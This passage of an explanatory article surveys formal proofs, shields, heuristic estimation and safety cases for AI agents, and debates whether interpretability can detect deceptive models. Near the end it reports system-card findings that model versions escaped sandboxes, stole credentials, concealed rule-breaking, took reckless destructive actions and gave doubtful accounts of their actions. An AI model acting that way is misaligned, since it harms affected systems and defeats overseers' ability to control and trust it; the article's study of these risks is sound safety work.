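
V(s) is the network's value function, as before, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a. This weighting keeps the trees small. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play the Atari game Pong perfectly, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

The strongest proof concerns a simplified Pong with one paddle and three walls. The network got the maximum score in 50 games, and a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. But by the 3/n rule, 50 perfect games are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. So the researchers combined the tree's rules and the game's equations of motion in one logical formula and used Z3, a program that solves such formulas, to search for any way to lose. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen gets back there within 40 steps, the same argument applies to its next trip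 down, and the tree never loses.

Z3 found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. After either of two repairs, adding a rule at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

The original network did not have this fault, although Bastani and colleagues point out that it may have others. An imitation can therefore have faults that the original lacks, and the proof about the repaired tree does not apply to the network.

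A second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, shows that a perfect score does not prove stability, which means that the cart and pole will settle at their target position. The reward only required the pole to stay up, so the network and the tree both scored perfectly although neither was stable. Proving stability required training another tree from a different controller, and the proof held only close to the target and for approximate equations of motion.

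These proofs don't require a tree that people can follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can trace a single decision through one of VIPER's deep trees but can't work out the tree's decisions for themselves. One tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes.

### When a proof about an imitation carries over

A proof about an imitation of an agent can be extended to the agent itself if someone also proves a limit on how far the two differ. Suppose an imitation of a heating controller provably never sets the boiler above 60°C, and its setting is provably within 3°C of the controller's in every situation. Then the controller never sets the boiler above 63°C.

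Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove such limits for sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which stand in for parts of a language model. They first showed how easily the active features change. When they replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after fell to 0.27 (1 means no change) in the worst layer of GPT-2. In one example, features about workplace culture replaced features about culturing a pathogen.

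They then proved limits on how much GPT-2 and its stand-ins could differ for a range of internal activity around each test sentence. The limits grew in later layers, arguably until the features could no longer be meaningfully interpreted. Retraining one stand-in cut its limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20 features provably stayed the same when the wording changed. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since small rewordings changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. The method handles only one layer at a time and doesn't yet scale to a whole model, so it can't support a proof about what the model will do.

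### A network behind a provable filter

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps the network as the policy but adds a shield, a program that blocks some of its actions. The shield's designers supply a safety rule and a world model, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next situation. A program then calculates two kinds of risk:

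risk(s, h) = the lowest probability, over all policies, of breaking the rule within h steps of situation s

risk(s, a, h) = the sum, over every next situation s′, of P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold that the user sets. A situation is safe if the shield allows every action, critical if it allows only some, and dangerous if every action is too risky but the agent has not yet broken the rule. In a dangerous situation, the shield allows only the least risky action.

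Three levels of trees explain the result. In the paper's example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and someone asks why the car may not keep its speed:

1. The first tree classifies the situation as critical, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. The second tree shows that the car may only brake, because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away.
3. The third tree shows what would happen at constant speed. The car would move to position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

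Keeping speed leads to position 5 with probability 1, and a collision is certain from there, so the risk is 1 × 1 = 1. Any threshold below 1 blocks the action.

The first tree has to classify every situation in the world model correctly, so it is an exact description of the shield's categories. The trees are also far smaller than the shield's lookup table:

| Task | Entries in the lookup table | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in second-level trees |
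|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, changing speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, changing speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different tree sizes for the largest task. Splitting the explanation into levels helped most where a single tree would have been large. Calculating the largest shield took 50 seconds on a laptop. The small trees depended on concepts that people supplied, such as the distance to the car ahead. The researchers measured explainability by tree size and left a user study for later, so it is still unknown how well people understand these trees.

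The guarantee comes from the calculation. The shield would block the same actions without the trees, just as the xSRL override works without its graph.

A threshold above zero also doesn't cap the total risk over a run. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after each action, but the shield lets it take another risk at the next step. In one test, an agent crossed a slippery grid with holes under a threshold of 7.5%. If such an agent took ten actions that each carried an independent 5% chance of a fall, it would fall in about 40% of runs. The highway and taxiing shields avoid this problem by setting the threshold to zero.

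### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

Shields and decision trees avoid the need to prove anything about how the network itself works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a network to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 small Transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. A computer can prove a network's accuracy by trying all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, but this takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

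The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order in which the numbers appear hardly matters. The researchers used part of this explanation to prove that if a network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about 4 million times fewer operations.

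| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also treat all numbers well below the largest as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement based on the mechanism | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee here, because the calculation gives a valid lower limit for any network of this type. If a network doesn't work as the explanation describes, the limit comes out low. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them this way on networks that learned a more abstract kind of arithmetic. Its new explanation gave shorter proofs of better guarantees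 than earlier explanations had.

The main obstacle to larger cases is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Any short explanation leaves small errors, and a proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way unless someone can show why they don't. When the researchers simplified several of the network's components separately, the proven limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. That network had a single layer, and errors have more chances to combine in a deeper one. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) looks for proofs using crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, but it too leaves for later part of the work of turning an explanation into a formal proof.

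These guarantees are averages, so they can hide rare harm. A guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on about 790,000 inputs, although the networks got only about 13,000 wrong on average.

### Estimating rare failures without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, hopes to avoid the noise problem by using heuristic arguments instead of proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) set out ARC's idea of these arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. New information can overturn a heuristic argument, but the argument could give an estimate where a proof is infeasible.

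These explanations would mainly be useful for failures too rare to measure by random sampling. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also raises this problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure needs about 3 million samples to estimate that chance, instead of about 10¹⁸.

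The estimate depends heavily on the structure being right. If the three conditions had a common cause and always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC's explanations also differ from the others discussed so far in that people don't need to understand them. An algorithm would use them to make the estimate, so they could be as large and hard to understand as the network itself. ARC conjectures that for any kind of network, an algorithm with a suitable explanation can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The algorithm may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network gives the same answer on 100 inputs and no known structure accounts for this, the algorithm may count that answer only for those 100 inputs. Good test results would therefore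 have almost no effect on the estimate for a model that behaves well only in tests.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can work for simple networks with random weights. The method starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, correlations and more complex statistics. With 256 neurons per layer, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. For eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

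The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Relative error is the right measure here because, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, a guess of zero is very accurate in absolute terms when an event is rare. That guess has a relative error of 100%.

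These networks were untrained, and their inputs followed a simple mathematical distribution. Wu and colleagues call trained networks a key challenge. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training, because someone could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could find the structure in its weights.

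Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, raises a different objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He points out that a language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in the world, so nothing inside the model fully explains it. An explanation therefore has to take some such facts as given. But also taking "the model behaves well when asked to" as given could hide the deception that ARC wants to detect, and Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts to allow.

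ARC replied in 2026 that it now intends to explain everything the network computes and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring the simplest ones. On this view, "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to accept without explanation, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model and needs explaining. The reply makes the goal clearer, but ARC has not yet shown that it is achievable. According to Matolcsi, the group's own researchers usually give the full plan a 10% to 20% chance of success, and he would put it much lower.

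A false explanation would also be more dangerous here than in a compact proof, because ARC does not require the algorithm to check that the explanation is true. ARC argues that a reliable way of producing explanations during training would be enough. If that process failed, the estimate could be far too low, with no warning.

### What a proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof shows only that the agent satisfies a written rule. The taxiing shield keeps an aircraft's heading within 20 degrees and its position within 0.8 metres of the centreline. It would let the aircraft hit a truck parked on the centreline, because its rule covers only heading and position. Nobody has a formal rule for language models that captures "does no unacceptable harm". The Alignment Research Center's plan needs a detector that recognises catastrophes, and the Center accepts that a model smarter than the detector could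 fool it.

The world model can also be wrong. Suppose it gives a 5% chance of slipping into a hole, but wet ice makes the real chance 10%. A shield that blocks moves with a risk above 7.5% will still allow this one. Bastani's team proved that their tree never loses at simplified Pong, which has no friction, but they could not prove this for the Atari game because they did not have its equations. Their proof for the pole balanced on a moving cart covered only ten steps and used a linear approximation. Proofs like these also assume that the agent receives correct readings, so a faulty camera can make the guarantee fail even if the policy is unchanged.

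Some situations fall outside both the rule and the world model. The highway model contains lanes, cars and speeds, but no pedestrians. If someone walks onto the road, the shield will treat the road as empty. The readable trees might help prevent this kind of mistake, since a reviewer who saw that they mention only other cars could ask about pedestrians before anyone used the system. Engineers can also have the system stop when something happens that the world model rules out, such as a car ahead braking harder than the model allows. That check would miss the pedestrian, because all the readings the model uses would look normal.

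## What an explanation can support in a safety case

Before an airport uses a taxiing system, it needs a proof about how the aircraft taxis, but also evidence about the proof's assumptions and about whether staff can take over if something goes wrong. Engineers bring such evidence together in a safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case as "an argument, supported by evidence" that a system is safe to use in its setting.

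### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is true or false. Evidence is something people can inspect, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The top claim ("this controller is safe for this building") is usually too broad to check directly, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until they can attach evidence to each one.

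An explanation of the controller's policy might support the claim that the controller responds sensibly to temperature, but not the claim that the boiler's emergency valve works. If the top claim depends on six smaller claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. A very good explanation therefore does little to strengthen a case that is weak elsewhere.

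Explanations can support a safety case before anyone uses the system, by helping experts identify hazards to test for and check that the model relies on sensible factors. After a failure, they can help engineers find the cause and confirm that a repair removed it. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, by Jessica Newman, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanations. Most used them internally, mainly so that engineers could check their models and look for misleading correlations.

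Safety cases still rarely use evidence about how a model works inside. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies. It lists 42 that explicitly use evidence from testing and similar observation, and 6 that explicitly use evidence about internal mechanisms.

### Weaning patients from a ventilator

Doctors in intensive care have to decide when a patient can breathe without a ventilator. They may have to put the breathing tube back urgently if they remove it too early, but waiting too long increases the risk of complications such as pneumonia. Jia's team trained a neural network on hospital records to predict from 25 features whether a patient would be ready within the next hour. The safety requirement was that these predictions be timely. The network only advises doctors, so it is simpler than most agents, but a safety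 case for an agent would have the same structure.

The team used three explanation methods, each to support a different claim:

| Method | What it showed | Claim it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Some patients whose tubes had to go back in made one prediction worse | The choice of trained network respects the safety requirement |
| DeepLIFT | Sedation, oxygen and ventilator settings mattered most | The network relies on clinically sensible factors |
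| Counterfactual examples | Reversing one patient's prediction took changes to at least five features | The network is robust for this patient |

Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a given prediction. For a training patient z and a test patient t:

effect of giving z more weight on the error for t ≈ −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here, g is the gradient of the error for that patient, which shows how the error would respond to small changes in the network's weights. H is a matrix that describes how the gradients change. A positive result means that z made the prediction for t worse.

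The team had to decide whether to train on patients who had needed their breathing tubes back within 48 hours, since doctors may have removed those tubes too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then chose a test patient for whom the two networks gave different predictions. The network trained without those patients correctly predicted that the test patient should stay on the ventilator. Of the 15 training patients whose data most worsened the other network's prediction, three had needed their tubes back, so the team left such patients out.

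That decision makes medical sense, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes mainly from one test patient, and three out of 15 is notable only if such patients made up much less than a fifth of the training data. Counting how often each network wrongly predicts that a patient is ready would be more direct.

DeepLIFT compares a network's activity on a real input with its activity on a reference input and divides the difference among the features. Averaged over all patients, the most important features were sedation, the oxygen level in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two measures of air pressure. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. The ranking agreed with a published checklist for weaning patients and with the clinicians the team consulted.

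This agreement is reassuring, but a network that only predicted clinicians' decisions could produce the same ranking. Some ventilator modes don't suit patients who are starting to breathe for themselves, so the mode may contain real information about readiness. But clinicians choose the mode, and the network might have learned that they change it once they have decided to start weaning. It would then be least useful when clinicians were unsure. To check for this, testers could look for patients whose mode changed for a reason unrelated to weaning, such as a faulty machine.

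For the last claim, the team used a program that looks for small changes to a patient's record that would reverse the prediction. The network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. The program found three altered records that scored below 0.5. Each changed at least five features, including a successful breathing trial, a lower pressure setting and a different ventilator mode. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness for this patient but accept that one patient is not enough to show it in general. The program also only generates examples, so changing fewer than five features might still reverse the prediction.

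Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are a valuable part of the safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. They acknowledge leaving the claims about data quality and correct software undeveloped, and they warn that hospitals would often need clinical trials before using such a system. They point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure the quality of explanation methods. An explanation also describes what a model does but doesn't show that the model should do it, so clinicians have to make that judgement.

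### Arguing from the cause of a failure

A safety case may also need to show that a known fault will not return. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 template, this is a root-cause argument. The developer lists the failures, the competing hypotheses about their cause, and the evidence that favours one hypothesis, such as the effect of removing a component. The developer then shows that a repair removes the cause and that the working system includes the repair.

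In their example, a risk-management system keeps crashing after long use. Engineers suspect a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating. When they update the part of the software that manages memory, the crashes stop, so they conclude that a memory leak was the cause.

This is abductive reasoning, or inferring the explanation that best fits the facts. Lee and colleagues warn that it depends on expert judgement and is prone to confirmation bias. Their own example needs a control, because installing an update often involves a restart, and a restart could postpone crashes that happen only after long use, whatever their cause. The engineers could reinstall the old software with the same restart and see whether the crashes come back. The Mythos 5 incident shows why such checks matter, because Anthropic's replays of it cast doubt on the model's own account of its actions.

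A confirmed root cause supports only the claim that the same fault will not recur for the same reason. Lee and colleagues therefore combine this claim with other arguments. In one of their argument patterns, access limits contain the system, a causal argument explains each newly found hazard and its repair, and new tests estimate the remaining risk.

### Whether a safety case needs an explanation at all

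Some critics think that a well-tested system needs no explanation, and they draw much of their case from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments based on convincing theories, however, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials eventually showed that they were wrong. These critics think hospitals should compare an AI system with current practice in careful trials, use it only for the tasks that the trials covered, and prefer the more accurate system even if nobody can explain it.

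*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends the value of interpretability in medicine against the charge that preferring it to accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". A model can do well on an accuracy test and still be dangerous to use. In a well-known case, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have denied it to asthma patients, and some could have died.

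The critics answer that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, and that the hospital should not use it for anything else. That rule is sound, but someone has to notice that deciding who needs intensive care is a different question, which is obvious once they see how the network treated asthma. The critics' argument is stronger the more of a system's intended use trials can cover, so it is weakest for agents that will meet situations no trial can reproduce.

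Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that people need to understand such models but objects to explaining them afterwards. Like Chung and colleagues, Rudin notes that an explanation that fully matched the model could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well while naming the wrong factors. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Race mattered in the linear model, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so race could matter in the linear model even if COMPAS used only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

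Rudin proposes using models that people can read in the first place. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. Different methods varied in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, but interpretable results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions by much more.

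The ventilator study is a good test of Rudin's position because it used the kind of structured data on which simple models supposedly do about as well as complex ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the chosen network scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. Rudin could reply that preparing the data better might close the gap. Complexity alone doesn't explain the gap, since a simpler neural network and a random forest both did worse than logistic regression. But a team that has tried and failed to close such a gap has a good reason to use the complex model. There is also no fully readable model that can do what a large language model does.

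In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) focus on doctors who use explanations to make decisions about individual patients. They argue that current methods are unlikely to fulfil the hope that explanations will build trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias in this setting, and that the ways these methods fail can cause problems for such decisions.

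*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such failures from lending. An approximate method such as SHAP can list different important features for the same applicant when run from different random starting points. A bank could also truthfully tell a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request, but not mention that she would have got it if she were a man.

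*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a reply in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Studies of people given explanations suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the explanation and the task. Pictures helped people work out why a robot had failed to make coffee, but explanations of used-car advice mainly made people accept more of the advice. If a safety case relies on doctors to catch a model's mistakes, it needs a trial that compares doctors with and without the explanations.

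### Looking inside advanced models

Tests of behaviour are less convincing when a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, makes this argument and compares looking for deception from the outside to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Amodei hopes that interpretability, the study of how models work inside, will lead to a "brain scan" with a high chance of finding problems such as lying or power-seeking. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though Amodei bet that a reliable scan would take five to ten years. He conceded that researchers had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, which is at most 3% of the total if, as he says may be true of even a small model, it contains a billion or more.

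Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once agreed with this argument but has changed his mind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that current lines of research will not make either interpretability or behavioural tests highly reliable for superintelligent systems. He thinks Amodei's side is right about the flaws in behavioural tests but overlooks equally deep flaws in interpretability. For example, the tools make errors, and a search that finds no deceptive mechanism may have missed one.

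Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards. Others include reading a model's chain of thought, questioning many copies of it to look for inconsistencies, and giving it staged opportunities to misbehave. Combining them helps only if they miss different things. If two checks each miss 20% of deceptive models, together they miss 4% if their errors are independent and 20% if they always miss the same ones. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Five such checks would achieve that if their errors were independent, but a capable deceiver would be trying to beat all five at once.

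Readers of Nanda's post raised two good objections. The first was that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Another reader answered that explanations so far account for at most 20% to 50% of the tiny parts they cover, and Nanda added that something harmful could hide in details that people thought they understood. The second objection was that companies train models to sound friendly, so a real model's internal activity may be a better guide than its words, even if the reverse is true in laboratory studies.

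Amodei and Nanda mainly disagree about how reliable interpretability can become. The planted-fault trials so far show that it sometimes helps, but not that it is reliable enough to certify a model. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 his team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work whose usefulness they could measure on current models.

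### How explanations affected releases in 2026

For each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card that reports the company's tests and its judgement of the risks. The 2026 cards include evidence from inside the models, but their main conclusions seem to depend more on the models' capabilities and observed behaviour.

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods, reports that Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find active features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Another summary, *Overview*, reports that earlier versions of the model had escaped from sandboxes, stolen credentials and covered up rule-breaking, and that features linked to concealment were active at the time. Anthropic also ran an intervention test of the kind that a safety case needs. According to Yalvaçer's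 *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the company looked for internal signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppressed those signs to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

Anthropic cited this model's large increase in capabilities as its reason for not making it generally available. *Overview* specifies that the concern was its skill at cyberattacks. That skill could have made the model too dangerous to release even if its internal activity had looked entirely innocent.

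In the June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. This makes innocent misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't show how often such actions will happen. Anthropic still rated the alignment risk (the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions) as "very low". In the release announcement, it based its conclusion about alignment on automated tests of behaviour, which found a low level of misconduct, similar to an earlier model's.

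A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued largely by comparison. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had the "very low" rating, and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This kind of comparison saves work but repeats any mistake in the earlier judgement. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", after disclosing that its models had broken into real systems. Any safety case that relied on the old rating would then have needed review.

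Such judgements are hard for outsiders to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, but does not test the models.

### Matching the conclusion to the evidence

The table lists the strongest conclusion that each kind of evidence supports. Like the licensing statements proposed for written reasoning, it is meant to stop people from claiming more than they have tested.

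| Evidence | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| A plausible explanation that nobody has tested | It suggests a hypothesis to test |
| An explanation that led testers to a harmful run | The agent is unsafe in that situation, whether or not the explanation is faithful |
| An intervention that changed the behaviour as predicted, when a control change did not | The named factor influences decisions in situations like those tested |
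| Better predictions with the explanation than without it, on new inputs | The explanation helps this kind of observer to predict this kind of behaviour |
| A repair that stopped a failure, which returned when engineers undid the repair | The repair removes this cause of this failure |
| A clean report from a method with known rates of missed faults and false alarms | Faults like the planted ones are less likely, by an amount that people can calculate |
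| Correct predictions, written in advance, about unfamiliar situations that someone else chose | The explanation deserves some trust in other situations of those kinds |
| A formal guarantee for the policy itself, or tests of all five conditions together with enough runs of the agent, plus evidence for the rest of the system | It supports safety within these stated limits |

The limits in the last row are those in the template for a testable claim, plus any assumptions behind a proof. Evidence from one row can't make up for missing evidence in another. For example, a hundred successful interventions on familiar inputs don't show that a reviewer would recognise a dangerous explanation.

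### What reopens the case

A safety case describes a particular system in a particular setting, so people should review it whenever a defeater turns up. The main ones are:

- **The model changes.** Jia and colleagues advise developers to generate explanations again after every update. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice.
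- **The setting changes.** New users, tools or instructions can all alter what an agent does. A hospital that records ventilator modes differently could disrupt one of the ventilator network's most important features without touching its weights.
- **The agent does something the explanation ruled out.** Engineers then need to find out whether the explanation was always wrong or has stopped being true.
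- **The explanation method fails a check**, such as the comparison with a scrambled network.

After some changes, a developer can update an earlier assessment instead of starting again. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updates the evidence and the possible routes to harm from an earlier risk report. A developer can do this more easily if the safety case records which claims depend on which evidence.

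Someone also has to notice when a change happens. Lee and colleagues found that at most about 10% of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and action after release. A safety case can make this link by naming a measurement and a limit in advance. For example, a hospital could track how often doctors have to reinsert a breathing tube within 48 hours of following the network's advice, and stop using the network if the rate exceeds the limit.
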